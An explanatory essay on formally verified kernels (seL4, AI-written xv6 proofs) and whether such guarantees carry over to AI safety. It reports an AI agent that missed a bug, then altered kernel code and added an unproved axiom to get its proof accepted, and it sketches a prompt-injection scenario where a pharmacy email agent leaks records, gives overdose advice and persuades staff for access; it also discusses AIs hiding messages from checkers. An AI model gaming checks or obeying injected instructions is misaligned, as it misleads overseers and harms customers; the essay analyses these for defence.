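The xv6 theorem is weaker than seL4's in other ways. It limits what the system may output but doesn't require any output, so a kernel that hung for ever would satisfy it. Running xv6 shows that it does respond, but the seL4 team proved that every kernel call returns. The seL4 proofs also establish, for several configurations, that one program's secrets cannot leak to another, which the xv6 proof does not show.

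If Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked full time for all 102 days, they spent less than 0.6 person-years, compared with 20 for seL4 and its tools. At their pace, a million lines would take about 84 person-years. The saving in human labour is very large, even though the comparison slightly overstates AI's advantage because the two researchers could build on an existing logic, Iris, and an existing processor model. The comparison also leaves out the cost of computing.

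The agents' proofs are also far longer, at about 240 lines per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4. Nobody has to read them, but a computer has to recheck them after each change, and the researchers constantly monitored how long that took.

The remaining human work was mostly design. The researchers' prompts were about three times as long as their paper. Without guidance, the agents described the file system in terms of raw disk blocks, and the specifications grew so long and fragile that the agents could not finish. They succeeded after the researchers made them introduce the concepts of files, directories and a directory tree. The agents also reasoned poorly about concurrency until someone had decided which piece of code controls which data.

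Those decisions reduce the work that invariants require. In the logic that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used, a piece of code needs an explicit right to change a piece of memory. Code without the right to change a list cannot damage it, so the prover can examine one function at a time. The number of invariants matters much less when these rights are divided well, but people had to find that division.

Changes that affected the whole proof also remained hard. When the researchers asked an agent to record, throughout the proof, which processor core was running, it began rewriting every specification and never finished. This resembles the reply-capabilities change, which was small in itself but affected everything.

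Another failure qualifies Kleppmann's argument about proof checkers. An agent was asked to verify the function that allocates the record for a new file, and it missed a bug there. It then altered the kernel's code and added an axiom, a statement the checker accepts without proof, to get around the problem. A checker that rejects invalid proofs will still accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The project therefore has an automatic job that lists every axiom the final result depends on, but people still have to decide whether the theorem is the right one.

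### Compilers, Linux and chips

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving predicted that compilers, the Linux kernel and major chips would be formally verified by 2027. This is easiest to imagine for compilers, because researchers had verified one, CompCert, largely by hand long before. But most programmers use compilers much larger than CompCert.

*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) reports a promising result for chips, a proof about a processor that runs instructions out of order to save time, as most fast chips do. The proof holds for any number of cores. AI agents wrote most of the proof and found a mistake in the specification, while the researchers reviewed about 500 lines of definitions by hand. The agents also helped design the processor, so this was not a test on a commercial chip.

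Linux looks furthest from being verified. It has tens of millions of lines, several thousand times as many as xv6. At xv6's ratio of proof to code, a proof for 30 million lines of code would run to about 7 billion lines, or 40 times the output of the Anthropic and Theorem project. Any one machine uses only a fraction of that code, so a proof covering just that fraction could be shorter. But Linux developers change the kernel every day, and each change would mean repairing the proof.

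## Whether a proof about a kernel carries over to AI

Making proofs easier to produce helps only if somebody can state what to prove. The third premise is that people can do for AI systems, or at least for the machines around them, what they did for a kernel. This requires a precise specification, a sufficiently accurate model of the world, and a system that a prover can reason about. Critics doubt that advanced AI offers any of these.

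### Specifying harm

seL4's abstract specification can be precise because every term in it, such as "thread" or "capability", refers to something the kernel itself creates and controls. "Harm" refers to effects on people and places outside the machine.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) illustrates the problem with a chatbot that must never misinform anyone. Its developers cannot know whether a user will post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so they don't even know whose minds to model. A genuine photograph can also mislead when someone shows it out of context, and it is unclear whether a specification should count that as misinformation.

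Dickson's other main example is a DNA synthesiser that must never make anything harmful. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes of one minimal cell, which has two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Advocates reply that they can specify something narrower than harm. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) suggests a conservative test for viruses. The test pairs every protein that the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and models whether any pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus cannot infect anyone, and showing this does not require simulating a human body. Ammann accepts that such a conservative test would also reject some useful gene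 therapies.

This problem is much smaller than Dickson's but still far from solved. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says proposals to prove DNA safe would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is too hard for current capabilities. The test also covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, inserting a sequence directly into human cells with the gene-editing tool CRISPR.

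In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted DNA sequences, and the synthesiser would refuse everything else. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed a machine that would judge which DNA is safe. "This sequence is on the list" involves no biology and is as precise as anything in seL4's specification. But the board now has the difficult job of judging which sequences are safe, and nobody can make a new sequence until the board approves it. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, had also proposed something stronger that a list does not provide, a conservative limit on the risk from any given sequence.

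Narrow specifications work best where engineers already measure the quantities that matter. A specification for an electricity grid, for example, can require that no line ever carries more than its rated current. Ammann describes such tasks as reach-avoid problems, in which a controller must reach a goal without ever entering a forbidden state. She does not extend the approach to chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. Dickson and Ammann therefore agree about chatbots.

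### When the hardware differs from the model

The seL4 theorem states that the kernel behaves as specified if certain assumptions hold, including that the processor and memory work as modelled. Two kinds of attack can make a machine fail while the theorem remains true.

Rowhammer exploits the way memory chips store bits, as small electric charges in closely packed rows of cells. A program that reads one row repeatedly and fast enough can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. In 2015, researchers at Google used this to take over a Linux machine from an ordinary program by flipping bits in the page tables, which record the memory that each program may use.

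seL4 keeps its page tables and capabilities in the same kind of memory. One flipped bit in the wrong place could give a program access to another program's data, even though the kernel had executed every instruction correctly. In seL4's model, memory changes only when something writes to it. Rowhammer makes that assumption false, so the theorem no longer applies to the machine. The main defences are in the hardware, such as memory that corrects errors or refreshes its cells more often, and they make the attack harder without ruling it out.

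seL4's confidentiality proofs do not exclude leaks through timing channels, because the model behind them leaves out timing. Suppose two isolated programs take turns on one processor and share a cache. The first fills the cache with its own data. The second then runs and displaces some of that data, and which parts it displaces depends on a secret key. When the first program runs again, it times its own reads. The slow reads show which data the second program displaced, and so reveal something about the key.

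The researchers behind seL4 designed a set of defences that they call time protection:

- The kernel gives each program memory that maps to a separate part of the shared cache.
- Each security domain gets its own copy of most of the kernel, because the kernel's own code leaves traces in the cache.
- On a switch between domains, the kernel clears the caches and other processor state that it cannot divide.
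- The kernel pads each switch to a fixed length, since the time it takes to clear a cache also reveals how the last program used it.

Many processors have no instruction that reliably clears all of this state, so the group worked with chip designers at ETH Zurich on a new RISC-V instruction that does. The group has built and tested time protection, but the proof that it works is unfinished.

Dickson generalises from cases where the software works and the problems come from the world outside it. The lander that took NASA's Perseverance rover to Mars ran verified software, but nobody had proved anything about the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%. Despite heavy investment, self-driving cars also have no proof that they will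 not crash.

Some people who are very worried about AI are also sceptical of proof. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book, argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. Its online supplement has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which answers no. It says a proof that a superintelligence would behave well is probably impossible even in principle, because we might be wrong about how the world works, a problem that already arises with computers.

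Ammann accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that the model only has to be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything the real system might do, and possibly more. If a room is at most 40 degrees now and warms by at most 2 degrees a minute, it will stay below 50 degrees for the next four minutes, whatever its exact temperature and rate of warming. This also answers Dickson's point that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely, since an upper limit is enough.

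seL4's proof already treats user programs in this way, so nobody has to predict what they will do. This works because the processor confines each program to a short list of possible actions. Biology offers no comparable list.

Overapproximation also weakens guarantees over longer periods. In the room example, the same limits allow 160 degrees after an hour, which makes the guarantee useless. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods for this kind of reason. Ammann replies that short periods can be enough, because with a backup controller like the one in Dalrymple's plan, a verifier has to look only a couple of steps ahead. A monitor also compares the real system with the model and switches control to a more conservative policy when they diverge.

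Hatfield-Dodds, replying under Ammann's post, calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound overapproximations are feasible. He likes the idea of monitoring but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. This goes too far, since a monitor can check the assumptions a proof depends on. But his objection does show that "guaranteed" is a strong word for a system whose safety depends partly on detecting in time that its model is wrong.

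Ammann's example of good modelling supports him more than her, because it shows that a model can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but, as Ammann notes, it had no proven limit on its error.

Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware to tie a proof to a particular system. This helps with copied or altered software, but it relies on another chip working as its designers intended.

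The two sides also disagree about whether AI can build the models in time. Dickson expected AI to help prove theorems, but thought it would not help much with modelling and specification until superintelligence, which would be too late. *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), published shortly before Dickson's critique, cites a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI a year or two later. On that timetable, there would be little time between the arrival of the tools and the danger. The AI-written proofs of 2026 confirm that AI can help prove theorems. They provide less evidence about modelling and specification, because they were proofs about programs, and people still made many of the decisions about what to specify.

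### Proofs about neural networks

The seL4 team designed their kernel to suit the proof and could state the invariants its code had to preserve. Developers of a neural network choose its architecture and training data, but training sets the weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Nobody can state what invariant a given group of weights preserves.

Researchers who verify networks therefore mostly treat them as mathematical functions and prove statements about inputs and outputs. The most common property is local robustness. For a network *f*, an input *x* and a small distance ε, it requires that

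*f(x′) gives the same classification as f(x) whenever no component of x′ differs from that of x by more than ε.*

If *x* is a photograph of a stop sign, the network will still classify it as a stop sign after any change of up to ε in the brightness of each pixel.

A fast way to prove this is to track the range of values that each neuron can take, but the ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same number, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives a range of −1 to 1. Errors like this build up from layer to layer.

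Exact methods avoid the error by splitting the problem into cases. A common type of neuron outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on, which gives two cases. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90, though a good solver can rule out most of them without checking each one. In 2017 researchers at Stanford proved properties of experimental collision-avoidance networks of this size, including that one network would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching.

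Methods have improved since then. *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned overview from Delegation Risk Framework, puts the limit at about a million neurons in specialised cases. The properties it lists are local robustness and bounds on how sharply a network's output can change with its input. Large language models have billions of weights, and even if the methods scaled that far, they would prove the wrong properties. A proof that a chatbot gives the same answer to nearly identical questions does not show that the answer is harmless.

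Advocates mostly accept this. Hatfield-Dodds calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", and Ammann largely agrees. Omohundro thinks the methods that work on simpler networks are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

Some researchers are more hopeful. The abstract of *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, a June 2026 PLDI keynote, describes frameworks that certify properties of frontier models, including the risk of catastrophic answers in conversation. It says the frameworks give stronger guarantees than benchmarks or red teaming. A guarantee about conversations can be statistical. For example, if 1,000 conversations drawn at random from a stated distribution contain no harmful answer, the true rate in that distribution is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This bound is useful, but unlike seL4's proof it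 does not cover every input, and an attacker has no reason to choose prompts from the stated distribution.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives another argument against hoping for a permanent guarantee. According to NIST (2026), the American standards agency where Vassilev works, his proof extends Kurt Gödel's logic to AI. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST takes Vassilev's result as support for constantly monitoring and updating AI systems. But such general limits need not prevent proofs about a particular system. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will halt, yet the seL4 team proved that every call to their kernel returns.

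Tegmark and Omohundro respond to the problem by keeping networks out of the final system where possible. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) describes "vericoding", in which a network writes code along with a proof that the code is correct. Reported success rates were 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The larger proofs of 2026 confirm what these figures show, that networks can write verified programs. Whether anyone can convert what a large network has learned into such a program is not established by these figures. Tegmark conjectures that people can extract a larger share of networks' knowledge as networks become more intelligent. If that is wrong, the verified programs may be much less capable than the networks, and Hatfield-Dodds expects such an approach to be uncompetitive.

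A gatekeeper avoids the need for conversion. In Omohundro's version, the network can run any computation, as long as a small checker accepts its proof that the solution meets the specification. The network's size no longer matters, because nobody has to prove anything about its weights.

A clever AI might still hide something in a valid solution, such as a message to another AI. To prevent this, Ammann would require a second proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so it would convey at most one bit of information. But few useful tasks have only one correct answer. Many different programs can sort a list, for example. In some cases, Ammann would therefore accept a weaker rule, one that limits how much information the AI's choice of solution can carry.

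Another commenter under Ammann's post asks what fraction of economically valuable work would fit such restrictions. Hatfield-Dodds similarly complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when arguing for feasibility, but cite the need for rigorous guarantees on current or near-future AI when arguing for importance. He grants that the two arguments often come from different people. The complaint still has force, because the domains where gatekeepers look feasible exclude the open-ended conversation many people use AI for.

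### An AI agent on seL4

Suppose a pharmacy uses an AI agent to answer customers' questions by email. The agent runs as an ordinary program on seL4 and consults a language model on a remote server. Its capabilities let it read the drug database and the customer's own record, and pass messages to a mail program. It has no capability to access the payment records, which another program on the same machine holds.

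An AI agent running on seL4 might read a customer's email that contains hidden instructions and start working for an attacker. It could then send the kernel thousands of malformed requests in search of a bug. If the machine runs a fully verified configuration and the proof's assumptions hold, the agent cannot crash the kernel, read the payment records directly or give itself new capabilities. The same is true of a far more intelligent agent, because the proof covers every request that any program could make. Applying these guarantees to AI therefore requires no new theory and no model of the agent's mind.

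The agent can still do a lot of damage with the access it has. It can tell the customer to take ten times the safe dose, and the kernel will correctly deliver the message to the mail program. It can email the customer's record to the attacker, because it is allowed to read the record and send mail. It can also persuade an employee to grant it access to the payment records, and the kernel will then correctly enforce the wider permissions.

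The pharmacy could block some of this with a small verified filter that lets the agent write only to the customer who asked, a rule that is easy to specify. The overdose would still get through, because it is not easy to specify that advice must be medically sound.

Moving the language model onto the same machine would weaken the guarantee. Large models usually run on graphics processors, which can write to memory without going through the main processor, and seL4's proofs assume that such devices are absent or behave correctly. The verified configurations also use only one processor core. The pharmacy would need more hardware protection and more proofs before it could treat the payment records as isolated from the model.

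Some current work aims at this layer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for verification to keep agents within approved systems and to enforce limits on what they can read, write or send out, though it acknowledges that verification cannot eliminate all risks. Keystone, a project funded by ARIA, is building verified software for serving language models to users. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that many customers' queries can share one graphics processor, so an isolation failure could be very serious.

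Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports verified software but says in his talk that it is no substitute for work on AI safety. One reader of Ammann's post replies that verified software and AI safety are closely connected, because AI companies' security is far too weak to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards its developers had put around it. Verified isolation would make that theft harder, even if no one ever proves a theorem about the model itself.
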